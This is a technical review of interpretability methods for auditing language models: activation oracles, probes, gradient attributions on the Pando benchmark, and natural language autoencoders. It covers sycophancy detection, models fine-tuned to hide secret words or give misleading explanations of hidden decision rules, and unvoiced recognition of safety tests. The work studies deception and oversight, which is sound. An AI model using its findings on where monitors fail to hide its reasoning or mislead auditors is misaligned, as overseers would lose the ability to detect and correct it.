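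The oracle was evaluated by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the share of all pairs of one sycophantic and one ordinary chain of thought in which the sycophantic one gets the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The oracle's AUC was 0.60 when it read the whole reply, though the summary gives about 0.55. With ten chains of each kind, the standard error is about 0.13 if each prompt supplied one chain, so both AUCs are compatible with guessing and with a fairly useful oracle.

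A probe on the same activations scored 0.77. Jakkli and colleagues concede that this is likely an overestimate, because they tested the probe on its training data, and a probe on vectors with thousands of numbers can fit almost any labels in a small sample. All the sycophantic chains end in B and all the others in A, so the probe may have learned to recognise the answer rather than the user's influence. A text classifier could separate the two groups perfectly by reading the last letter. The 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the activations contained evidence of sycophancy that the oracle missed.

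Bauer and colleagues attribute the oracle's poor results largely to its tendency to answer "no" to almost any question. An oracle that gave "yes" a probability of 4% on every sycophantic reply and 1% on every other reply would always answer "no". Its accuracy on a balanced test would be 50%, but its AUC would be 1, because every sycophantic reply would get a higher probability of "yes" than any other reply. On their own sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. They calculated the AUC by comparing the oracle's scores for the tokens "Yes" and "No" instead of using its answers.

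This reply to Jakkli and colleagues is incomplete, because they also reported AUC. The reply works if they computed AUC from yes/no verdicts. AUC is then the average of the accuracy on sycophantic cases and the accuracy on the others, so an oracle that always answers "no" gets 0.5. If they used graded scores, the disagreement must come from something else, such as the small sample or the wording of the questions.

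A high AUC also isn't enough for an auditor to decide whether a particular reply is sycophantic. The auditor needs a threshold, and finding a good one takes labelled examples. With enough of those, the auditor could train a probe.

The 0.83 also means little without a text-only baseline, which Bauer and colleagues don't give for this test. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a similar task, also with Qwen3-32B and moral dilemmas. They ran the model 50 times with the user's preference and 50 times without it, and counted a reply as sycophantic if the preference had reliably changed the answer. Their main score is the share of sycophantic cases caught multiplied by the share of other cases correctly labelled as not sycophantic. Guessing at random gets 0.25 and always answering "no" gets zero. A linear probe on the activations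 scored 0.809 and GPT-5.2, reading the chain of thought with a few labelled examples, scored 0.825, so activations had no advantage over the text on this task.

Ivanova and colleagues also found that the target tends to be sycophantic when it is unsure. A classifier given only a measure of this uncertainty reached an AUC of 0.83. In one of their examples, the sycophantic chain of thought contains the phrase "a bit torn". Bauer and colleagues' oracle could have reached the same score just by detecting hesitation, which a careful reader can often see in the text.

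In more recent results scored by AUC, reading the text still does better than reading activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares methods on five tests of misbehaviour, including sycophancy (tested in a similar way to Bauer and colleagues), lies under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The average AUC was 0.796 for an activation oracle, 0.776 for follow-up questions to the target model and 0.828 for a more capable model that read the transcript. With guessing as the weak baseline and the transcript reader as the strong one, the oracle's surviving share is −11%. The target wrote no chain of thought in these tests, so the transcript reader had less to read than it would with a reasoning model.

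### How many tokens the oracle reads

Bauer and colleagues also object that Jakkli and colleagues gave the oracle too few activations. On questions about backtracking in Qwen3-8B, the original oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it read activations from only the last token and 2.10 when it read them from the last 50. Bauer and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B the same questions with the full text. The oracle matched its score at about 20 tokens and beat it at 50. Jakkli and colleagues had given the oracle about seven tokens at most, so their backtracking study probably underestimates it.

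This is the most favourable result for the oracle on reasoning traces, because the text-only model had everything the target had written, so the oracle couldn't have won just by recovering that text. But it might have won because it was better at answering questions. It had trained on a million examples, while its competitor was an ordinary chat model with eight billion parameters. When Bauer and colleagues trained a text-only model on the oracle's objective in an early experiment, the two performed similarly. An auditor could also use a much stronger model to read the text, and an average of 2.10 out of 5 shouldn't be hard to beat.

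The number of tokens also affects which explanation a test can rule out. An oracle given activations from 50 tokens can find a doubt that the target represents across several sentences, but it can also recover those sentences. An oracle given a single vector can do little of either. In Denamganaï's experiments, a language model had to pick the one true account of a conversation out of nine. Its score when given evidence about the wrong conversation served as the floor. Reading the oracle's description of one vector closed 19% of the gap between that floor and a perfect score, while reading the transcript closed 92% to 100%.

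Bauer and colleagues suggest filtering out invented answers by repeated sampling. On the secret-word models, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 19.4% of the cases remained, and 94.3% of those were right. The filter also discarded about 60% of the correct answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) also finds resampling useful for estimating confidence, whereas an oracle's stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

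However, agreement between samples doesn't rule out text inversion, because an oracle that recovers a nearby keyword may recover it in every sample.

### Training questions that the text doesn't answer

Bauer and colleagues blame much of the oracles' vagueness on the questions in Pan and colleagues' data. Many of these ask for a detail of a long system prompt that the activations may not contain, so training on them rewards guessing. To replace them, Bauer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of thought written by the target and asked it to split the text in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from that part's activations, which are all the oracle gets.

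This makes repeating nearby words a poor strategy, at least when the questions are as hard as intended. But Sonnet can't see the activations, so it can only guess which questions they could answer. When it guesses wrong, the oracle again learns to make something up. The questions are also about text the target was about to write, so anyone with the target and the first part of the text could have the target continue it and read the result.

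Bauer and colleagues evaluated the new oracle on AObench, their collection of eleven tests, including the secret words, sycophancy, missing information and backtracking, along with grades for vagueness and invented detail. On a scale where chance scores zero, the original recipe scored 0.244. Replacing the questions alone raised this to 0.310. The full recipe, which also uses more of the target's own writing, stronger insertion of the activations and vectors from five layers instead of one, reached 0.435. In the workshop version, they report no substantial gain from using several layers.

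AObench corrects its scores for chance but not for what a reader of the text could achieve. The rise from 0.244 to 0.435 therefore shows that the new oracle is better than the old one, but not how either compares with a model that reads the chain of thought. Bauer and colleagues say that in many settings, though not all, reading the chain of thought leads to the same insight.

One of the tests, "Not Just Reading Tokens", makes the fixed-words control a routine check. It gives the oracle activations from the same tokens in different contexts and measures whether the answers differ meaningfully, whether or not they are right. A model card on FriendliAI's site, for an oracle that reads a newer Qwen model, lists a score of 0.911 on this test and a 75% rate of plausible but wrong answers on the test for invented detail. An oracle can evidently respond to the activations and still misreport what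 is in them.

### Where reading the chain of thought fails

Ivanova and colleagues designed nine tasks to be hard for someone who reads only the chain of thought. Besides sycophancy, the tasks include predicting whether the target is about to stop reasoning and whether it accepted an answer because the prompt attributed that answer to a Stanford professor. In the final version of the professor task, the professor is always right. When the hint could be wrong, text readers reached an AUC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was correct.

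They compared three kinds of probe with GPT-5.2 and with TF-IDF, a simple classifier based on how often words occur in the text. They also tested each method on a kind of problem it hadn't trained on. The probes did best on the stopping task, with AUCs above 0.90 on the new problems. GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing on those problems, predicting an imminent stop in at least 93% of cases when the true rate was half. On the professor's hints, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 on familiar problems and the best probe scored 0.66. On new problems, GPT-5.2's score without examples fell to 0.46, while one probe scored 0.67.

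Ivanova and colleagues report that methods other than language models won on six of the nine tasks. Those methods include TF-IDF, which reads only text, so their wins are not necessarily wins for activations. Across the seven main tasks, only TF-IDF and a probe that reads the whole sequence of activations scored clearly above chance on new problems. Much of GPT-5.2's disadvantage may therefore come from having seen few or no labelled examples. The fairest test of activations on these tasks compares a probe with a text classifier trained on the same data. On sycophancy, TF-IDF's score fell the least when the subject changed from moral dilemmas to sarcasm, while the probes fell to chance.

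*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (2026), a later version of the work, adds human reviewers and text readers with optimised prompts. Both often did no better than chance, and no method did best in every case. The tasks are hard, and reading activations doesn't consistently make them easier.

Bauer and colleagues' narrowly trained oracles did no better than linear probes on these tasks. A probe takes far less compute to train and run, so there is little reason to use such an oracle here. The case for oracles depends on questions that nobody has labelled examples for, such as why a model changed its answer, and the natural alternative for those questions is a strong text reader.

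The tasks are also limited as a test of privileged information, because Ivanova and colleagues find most of the right answers by running the target many times, for example with and without the user's preference. An auditor who can run the target could do the same without its activations. The same limit applies to the finding in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) that a probe can decode a model's final answer with high confidence while the model is still writing reasoning that doesn't disclose it. Ivanova and colleagues measure a model's early confidence without activations by interrupting the chain of thought with "So, the answer is:" and reading off the probabilities of the possible answers. A probe avoids these extra runs, which matters to a company that wants to check every conversation.

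## Hidden decision rules in models that explain themselves well, badly or not at all

A white-box method can look useful only because nobody asked the target model the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. It could have affected the tests on secret-keeping models, because nobody can be sure they found the best question. To control how much asking could reveal, Zhong and colleagues trained some models to explain their decisions correctly, some to explain them wrongly and some to give no explanation.

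Asking the model worked best when its explanations were correct. When they were wrong or absent, measuring how strongly each part of the input affected the decision worked best. Readings from the logit lens and sparse autoencoders added almost nothing in any condition.

### A rule in the weights

Each model makes yes/no decisions in one of three settings: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Each input has ten fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers. The hidden rule is a decision tree, a branching series of tests on single fields that ends in a yes or a no. A tree of depth 3 tests three fields on the way to each answer and ignores the other seven. Zhong and colleagues used depths from 1 to 4.

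In Zhong and colleagues' example for the policy setting, one path through the tree leads to yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The table shows the reason a model with this rule learns to give for answering yes.

| Condition | Reason in the training data |
|---|---|
| Faithful | Oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70 |
| Misleading | The user is unauthorised, request complexity is above 80 and the user's trust score is below 50 |
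| No explanation | None: the training example ends after the answer |

The misleading reasons come from a second random tree that shares no fields with the real one. The model's decisions still follow the real rule.

There are 20 models for each combination of setting, depth and condition, or 720 in all. Each is a copy of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, fine-tuned on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 sentence templates. Zhong and colleagues kept a model only if it followed its rule more than 95% of the time on a template it had not seen in training. They trained the rules into the weights because a white-box method could find a rule in the prompt by reading the prompt, as in text inversion.

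### Ten examples and at most one extra source

For each model, an auditor sees ten inputs with the model's answers and predicts the answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from the ten examples, and GPT-4.1 applies it to the new inputs. Zhong and colleagues balanced the 100 inputs so that half the answers are yes. Always predicting the more common answer among the ten examples is right 48% of the time, because that answer is then the less common one among the other 90.

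Every version of the auditor has the same ten examples and gets at most one extra source of information about them:

- **Asking.** The experimenters prefill the model's own answer and "because", and the model continues for ten tokens.
- **Gradient.** This measures how much a small change in each token's input vector would move the model between yes and no. Adding up the tokens that describe a field gives the field's score.
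- **RelP.** Relevance patching changes the rules for passing the gradient back through the layers. *RelP* (2025) reports that it predicts the effect of replacing an activation more accurately than the standard gradient method.
- **Readings of activations.** These are the top tokens from the logit lens, the tokens whose input vectors most resemble the activation, or labelled features from a sparse autoencoder.
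- **Circuit tracing.** This produces a graph of how learned features influence one another between the input and the answer.

This is an addition test, because the auditor with a white-box method also has everything the examples-only auditor has. The budget is matched too, since no method can query the model on more inputs than another. *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, one researcher's account of the project, says the team wanted to avoid the unequal budgets of earlier benchmarks such as AuditBench.

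The comparison between white-box methods and asking the model tests one extra source as a replacement for the other, because the auditor with RelP doesn't see the model's explanation. It can't show whether RelP would help an auditor who had already asked.

### How much a white-box signal can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on the gain. Let D be the labelled examples, V the model's explanation, W the white-box signal, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with X and the information in brackets. Then

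0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. It is measured in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 0.69 nats.

In the proof, someone thinks the answer is yes with probability p, so their best guess is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. If seeing W changes p to q, their chance of being right rises by at most |q − p|. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how large |q − p| can be for a given amount of information, and averaging over the possible values of W gives the bound.

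If a model's explanation reveals its whole rule, the explanation is enough to predict the model's answer to every new input with certainty. Given the explanation, the mutual information between any white-box signal and the answer is then zero, so the signal can't improve the prediction, however much it reveals about the model. A benchmark therefore has to control what the model says about itself.

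When the models give no explanation, RelP beats the examples alone by 4.7 percentage points. Doubling the square of 0.047 gives 0.0044, so an ideal predictor would need at least 0.0044 nats from the signal to gain this much. That is less than 1% of the uncertainty in a coin toss. A signal with 0.1 nats could add up to 22 points. The formula allows a gain of 59 points from a signal that reveals the result of a coin toss, although the largest possible gain is 50. The bound is therefore only restrictive when the signal carries almost no information.

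It also applies to ideal predictors, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. A white-box method can raise GPT-5.1's score without adding any information, by pointing to a pattern in the ten examples that GPT-5.1 missed. The measured 4.7 points therefore don't prove that RelP supplied even 0.0044 nats.

### Asking, gradients and readings

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on the 90 new inputs, averaged over settings and depths. The last two methods use only the ten examples and no language model.

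| What the auditor has besides the examples | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Similar tokens | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
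| *Vote among decision trees* | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| *Nearest of the ten examples* | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |

The averages for the language-model auditors have 90% confidence intervals of about two points either way. The examples-only auditor never sees an explanation, but its score still differs by two points between conditions because each condition has its own random rules. Comparisons within a condition are more reliable because every method is tested on the same models.

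With faithful explanations, asking adds 8.8 points to the examples-only score and RelP adds 6.4, so RelP's surviving share over asking is −38%. The test probably still underestimates asking, because the model gets only ten tokens for its explanation. The faithful reason in the policy example is longer than that, and for deeper rules the auditor would often have seen only the start of the explanation. A limit of 40 tokens would have avoided this with little extra computation.

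When the explanations are misleading, asking the model scores 1.9 points lower than using the examples alone. The auditor names the misleading fields 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. The damage is fairly small, probably because GPT-5.1 can check a proposed rule against the ten labelled answers and reject one that doesn't fit. RelP scores 5.6 points higher than asking in this condition.

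Asking also helps a little when the models have had no training in explanation. At depth 1, asking gets 97.0%, compared with 94.4% for the examples alone and 96.6% for RelP. The label "no explanation" describes these models' training, and the researcher notes in an account of the project that some of them still give relevant reasons when asked.

The logit lens, the similar tokens and the sparse autoencoder score within about one point of the examples alone. Zhong and colleagues say circuit tracing does too, but it scores 1.7 and 2.3 points lower than the examples alone in two of the three conditions. Its output can reach about 200,000 tokens, which may make it harder for GPT-5.1 to find the pattern in ten short examples. Four other ways of choosing sparse autoencoder features did no better.

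### A better use of the same examples

The vote among decision trees is a stronger black-box baseline than GPT-5.1 with the examples alone, scoring two to four points higher without any further queries to the target. The program generates 200,000 random trees, discards those that disagree with any of the ten examples, and predicts whatever most of the remaining trees predict.

RelP's surviving share is 55% with no explanations, 48% with faithful ones and 5% with misleading ones, using GPT-5.1 with only the examples as the weak baseline and this program as the strong one. Neither method receives the explanations, so much of this variation is probably noise. Averaging the scores over the three conditions gives a share of about 40%.

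The program has an advantage that a real auditor would lack, because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree over the ten fields. Zhong and colleagues include it for calibration, not as a realistic competitor. But its score shows that GPT-5.1 doesn't use all the information in the examples, so part of RelP's gain could come from helping a weak reasoner. To test whether the RelP scores also help a stronger reasoner, one could give them to the tree program, for instance by giving more weight to trees that use high-scoring fields.

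An attempt to improve on RelP has the same ambiguity. Zhong and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code try 78 variants of the auditor over about 25 hours. The best variant combined RelP with asking the model and scored 82.7% on car purchases, against 80.7% for RelP. In the other two settings the gain was 1.4 points, and with misleading explanations it was 0.8.

Some of the new auditor's improvements needed no access to the model. It searched the examples for promising thresholds, and its instructions told GPT-5.1 to start with a simple rule and check it against every example. The examples-only auditor kept its original instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the white-box signal contributed. Zhong and colleagues also report the new auditor's results only for models whose explanations were absent or misleading. Testing it on models with faithful explanations would show whether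 RelP adds anything beyond those explanations.

### Finding the fields without finding the rule

RelP has a much larger lead in identifying which fields matter. Zhong and colleagues measure this with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the fields named by the auditor that are in the rule and the share of the rule's fields that the auditor names. The table shows both kinds of score, as percentages, for models trained without explanations.

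| Depth | Accuracy: examples only | Accuracy: RelP | Lead | Field F1: examples only | Field F1: RelP | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 2.2 | 92.5 | 98.6 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 90.4 | 6.5 | 75.5 | 90.2 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 70.9 | 6.4 | 44.5 | 67.9 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 3.6 | 34.0 | 56.7 | 22.7 |
| **Average** | **75.0** | **79.7** | **4.7** | **61.6** | **78.4** | **16.8** |

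At depth 1, the examples are nearly always enough to work out the rule. At depth 4, the auditor with RelP names slightly under half of the relevant fields, and 81% of the fields it names are relevant. It identifies fields far better than the examples-only auditor does, but its predictions are only slightly more accurate because knowing the fields isn't enough to predict the answers. A tree of depth 4 has 16 endpoints, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them. Even if the auditor knew all four fields and every threshold, it would have to guess the answers at the other six or more.

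An auditor who wants to know whether a model takes oversight into account may care more about the field than about the exact threshold. F1 is the better measure for that purpose, and on F1 the tree program compares less well with RelP. It averages 68.0% with no explanations and 70.7% with misleading ones, while RelP averages 78.4% and 75.6%.

RelP's lead in accuracy also depends on how many examples the auditor has. With three examples instead of ten, the lead grows to about ten points when explanations are absent or misleading. It shrinks as the number of examples rises to 50, though the ranking of methods stays much the same. RelP therefore reduces the number of queries an auditor needs, which helps when queries are expensive or might let the target detect the audit. Enough queries could reveal anything RelP reveals in these models, because each rule is defined entirely by how the model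 answers different inputs.

### Why gradients differ from readings

To find out what the white-box methods respond to, Zhong and colleagues scored the five two-valued fields in the 80 car-purchase models trained without explanations. For the logit lens, a field's score was the strength of the token that names it, such as "condition". For a sparse autoencoder, the score was based on the features whose labels mention the field. They then calculated how much of the variance in the scores came from the field's identity, its value, and whether the model's decision rule used it.

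| Method | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

RelP gives a field a high score mainly when the decision depends on it, while the logit lens gives some field names high scores regardless of the rule. Across all ten fields, the average AUC for separating relevant fields from irrelevant ones is 0.90 for RelP, 0.85 for the gradient, and about 0.50 (no better than guessing) for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders.

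One model's hidden rule is to buy any used car. For a used BMW, RelP gives its highest score, 7.85, to the car's condition and 6.82 to its price. Near the top of the model, the logit lens shows mostly "yes", which the auditor already knows from the example. One way of choosing sparse autoencoder features selects references to the BMW brand, which are accurate but irrelevant to the decision.

Zhong and colleagues describe this as the difference between representing the task and computing the decision. A field matters if changing it would change the model's answer, and the activations on a single input may not show that. A gradient measures something closer to it. The analysis doesn't establish that the activations lack the information, because it tests tokens and feature labels and would miss a useful feature with a vague label.

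A black-box auditor could also test a field's effect by changing it and querying the model again. Testing all ten fields on one car takes eleven queries, one for the original and one for each change, though a field that makes no difference for that car might matter for another. Zhong and colleagues themselves determine which fields are relevant by resampling each field's value 10,000 times. Their auditors had to use ten random inputs, and when Claude Code proposed changing field values, the researchers told it this was against the rules. The restriction keeps the comparison fair, but it also rules out the obvious black-box alternative to a gradient. An auditor free to choose ten inputs might substantially reduce RelP's lead.

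### Small models with artificial rules

The rules are often simpler than their depth suggests. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the car-purchase models. They found that a single field exactly reproduces the answers on the test inputs for 10 of the 20 rules at depth 2 and 2 of the 20 at depth 3. This contradicts Zhong and colleagues' statement that each rule depends on exactly as many fields as its depth. The discrepancy arises because the answers at the ends of the tree are chosen at random, so both branches of a test can lead to the same answers, in which case the test has no effect.

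Averages over many models also hide large differences between runs. When Wang and colleagues ran the RelP auditor five times on one depth-3 model, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and it proposed a different rule almost every time. The white-box scores were the same in each run, so the variation came from how GPT-5.1 interpreted them.

The training may have affected the results too. Wang and colleagues found that the models trained only on yes/no answers got worse at ordinary conversation, and one wrote nothing when asked to explain its decision. Such silence is a side effect of training on one-word answers and shouldn't count as concealment. Wang and colleagues then retrained all 80 models on the same rules with a less damaging method. The logit lens results tended to improve most on the models that recovered most of their general ability.

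In one case, GPT-5.1 used logit lens readings from the original model and proposed a rule based on price alone in four of five runs, with 56% accuracy. With readings from the retrained model, it included the car's brand in four of five runs, with 74% to 77% accuracy. It saw the same ten examples both times, so the improvement came from the logit lens. The method's failure in the original test may therefore be partly due to how Zhong and colleagues trained the models, though this case doesn't show that the logit lens now beats the examples alone on average.

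As a check on the training data, Zhong and colleagues mixed general web text into the training of 60 car-purchase models with depths of 1 to 3. On these models, the logit lens scored 82.8% and the examples alone scored 78.4%. The researchers still describe the non-gradient methods as scoring close to the examples alone, which is again open to doubt. The logit lens's 4.4-point lead could be chance with so few models, but it is nearly as large as RelP's lead in the main results.

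In an account of the project, the researcher trusts the negative results more than the positive ones, because each field corresponds closely to a few input tokens, which makes it easy to add up gradients by field. A real model might base a decision on something spread over a long conversation, such as whether the user seems to be testing it, and there would then be no obvious set of tokens to score. The negative results are also limited, because the sparse autoencoders and circuit tracer came from the original Gemma and were not trained on the fine-tuned models, so they may have had no feature for what those models had learned.

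None of the main methods is a trained verbal reader, such as an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder, and the logit lens results may not carry over to these readers. The closest evidence comes from tests by Karvonen and colleagues, in which neither kind of reader improved predictions. They got the same result with a second target, Qwen3-8B, and with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors on the original target. Gemini's predictions became significantly worse when it used a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. So the failure wasn't limited to one predictor, but those tests didn't include gradients or RelP.

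The Pando models are public, so researchers could train an oracle on the original Gemma 2 2B and ask it which fields decided each of the ten answers, using the original model's activations as a control. To judge whether this was worth the effort, they would need to compare the oracle with RelP and with a black-box auditor that could choose its own inputs.

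## Natural language autoencoders and suspicions the model does not voice

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words without needing a question, whereas an activation oracle answers only the questions an auditor thinks to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They gave it to auditing agents and also used it to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without mentioning them. Such readings are hard to check, because nobody knows what the model recognised. A reader can also recognise some tests from the transcript alone, so the natural baseline is a model that sees only the transcript. Nobody appears to have run that baseline on these transcripts.

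### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the target. The describing model gets a fixed prompt that asks for the content of a vector, with the activation in place of one token. It responds with four or five short snippets. The rebuilding model, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads these snippets. A learned linear map then turns its vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

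Copies of the target model produced nonsense without further training, because they had never been trained to take an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both models on text summaries. They cut passages off at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features of each passage that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The describing model learned to produce this list from the activation, and the rebuilding model learned to produce the activation from the list. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so at this stage the NLA learned to write what someone reading the text would guess about a model's thinking.

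Reinforcement learning then takes over, and no more summaries are necessary. The describing model samples a description z of an activation h and earns the reward

r = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the rebuilding model's guess and all activations have length 1. Descriptions that lead to closer guesses become more likely, while the rebuilding model keeps training on the new descriptions. A penalty discourages the describing model from drifting far from the style of the summaries. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as the guesses improved.

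The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is the mean over many activations. Always guessing the average activation gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Training on the summaries typically gives an NLA an FVE between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning brought the Claude NLAs to between 0.6 and 0.8.

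### What the reconstruction score rewards

The reward doesn't require a description to be true, or to be about the model's thinking rather than the text. A description that just quotes the input should score very well, because the rebuilding model starts with the target's own lower layers and could almost recompute the activation from the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some quotation in their descriptions but argue that an NLA can't copy the whole input, because descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the contexts are longer. However, a short quotation may be enough to rebuild the activations well. In the discussion of the forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), a researcher reports training an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the text rather than summarise it. Given the exact quotation, the rebuilding model reached an FVE of 0.81. The describing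 model was bad at producing quotations, so the two models together reached only 0.19 after the first stage of training, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary NLA. After reinforcement learning they reached 0.67, indistinguishable from the ordinary NLA.

The descriptions still quoted the text inaccurately. For a passage of diet recipes, the NLA wrote loosely related text about low-carbohydrate meals and got only the final fragment, "macaron", exactly right. So a rough imitation of the text can get as much reward as a description of what the model is supposedly thinking. The researcher calls this a quick experiment and has little confidence in the details.

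The post's main experiment began training an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately implausible descriptions. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary NLA, although a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. Even the implausible descriptions usually named the last token correctly, which may account for much of the score. Training did remove content that didn't help reconstruction. When every starting summary ended with a demand to destroy Carthage, the demand disappeared within 100 training steps.

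Denamganaï proves more generally that a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean. If an NLA consistently swapped the meanings of some words, and the rebuilding model swapped them back before making its guess, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead a person who read them in ordinary English.

Reconstruction scores also need a floor, because activations from one model tend to resemble each other. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measures how similar the rebuilt activations are to activations from the wrong texts and corrects the score for it:

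corrected score = (cosine similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

With a floor of 0.5, for example, a cosine similarity of 0.92 would give a corrected score of 0.84. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 after this correction, so it conveys much more than what all activations have in common. But the floor is a prior-only baseline and can't rule out text inversion, since a description that quoted the right text would also beat it.

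Dingeto then replaced single claims in the descriptions with false alternatives. This noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. That figure is a lower bound, because the method also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect on the score, but masking their content words sharply reduced it, which suggests the score depends on the gist of a description and hardly at all on its details.

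NLA descriptions often get details wrong. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the descriptions from four released NLAs against the source texts and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. When they retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own NLAs.

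These figures measure agreement with the text, so an accurate report of an unvoiced suspicion counts as an unsupported claim, and a perfect quotation counts as flawless. Rewarding agreement with the text could therefore encourage text inversion. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added such a reward for the last 50 training steps. The claims became more accurate, but the NLA got worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

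### Accuracy tests and the text behind them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on five tasks with known answers, such as classifying a text or inferring a user's traits from the context. Scores rose on all five during training. They concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on every task, but they didn't test one. They use the tests to compare NLAs with each other, mainly at different points in training.

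The tests suit that purpose because the texts stay the same during training, so a higher score means more of the relevant information reaches the description. But the NLA might simply have become better at recovering the text. On classification, the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%, so the NLA probably already had most of the ability after the training on summaries.

Lek and colleagues had a language model answer similar questions using only the descriptions. With descriptions from the released NLAs, it picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

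They also compared each description with one of a closely related text that had the opposite answer. If one text says that Alice lent Bob a book and the other says that Bob lent it to Alice, a description that mentions only a loan doesn't help a reader tell who lent the book. Before reinforcement learning, the right description made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the wrong description did. Soon after reinforcement learning began, it made the correct answer three to eleven times as probable. This comparison rules out guessing from the topic, but it doesn't show that activations add information beyond the text, because they didn't test a reader given only the text.

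Denamganaï compared NLA descriptions with the transcript in tests where a language model had to pick out the true account of a conversation. Descriptions from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B closed 12% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, and those for Gemma-3-12B closed about 25%. The transcript closed more than 90%.

Bazzani and Mossing report the most favourable comparison with a text-only baseline. They tested whether an NLA can bring out what a model has picked up from a text but can't state. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. The model answered either from the text or from the NLA's descriptions of its activations at four to eight random positions. Across 32 phrasings of the prompt, it almost always did better with the descriptions.

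Qwen did better from the NLA's descriptions than from the text alone, but Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen did from the descriptions. The NLA therefore saved Qwen some work, but a stronger model could get the information from the text. Training may also have helped, since the model that wrote the descriptions had practised listing a text's features and the Qwen model that answered from the text had not. To separate the two effects, the researchers could train a copy of Qwen to write the same kind of description from the text, then have Qwen answer from that description.

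### One text in three models

An NLA can convey information that the text doesn't contain. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* shows this with a control that keeps the text fixed and changes only the target's weights.

The targets are fine-tuned versions of four open models, with three versions of each model that hide the words "moon", "ship" and "snow" respectively. The NLAs are the released ones, trained on the original models and not adapted to the fine-tuned versions. The researchers ask for the secret with four prompts that contain none of the words, then use the NLAs to describe the activation at every token of the prompt and the chat template. At each of these positions, all three versions of a model have processed the same text.

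The descriptions contain the version's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this difference, which must come from the fine-tuned weights. The 2.8% also shows how rarely the describing model produces one of these words by chance.

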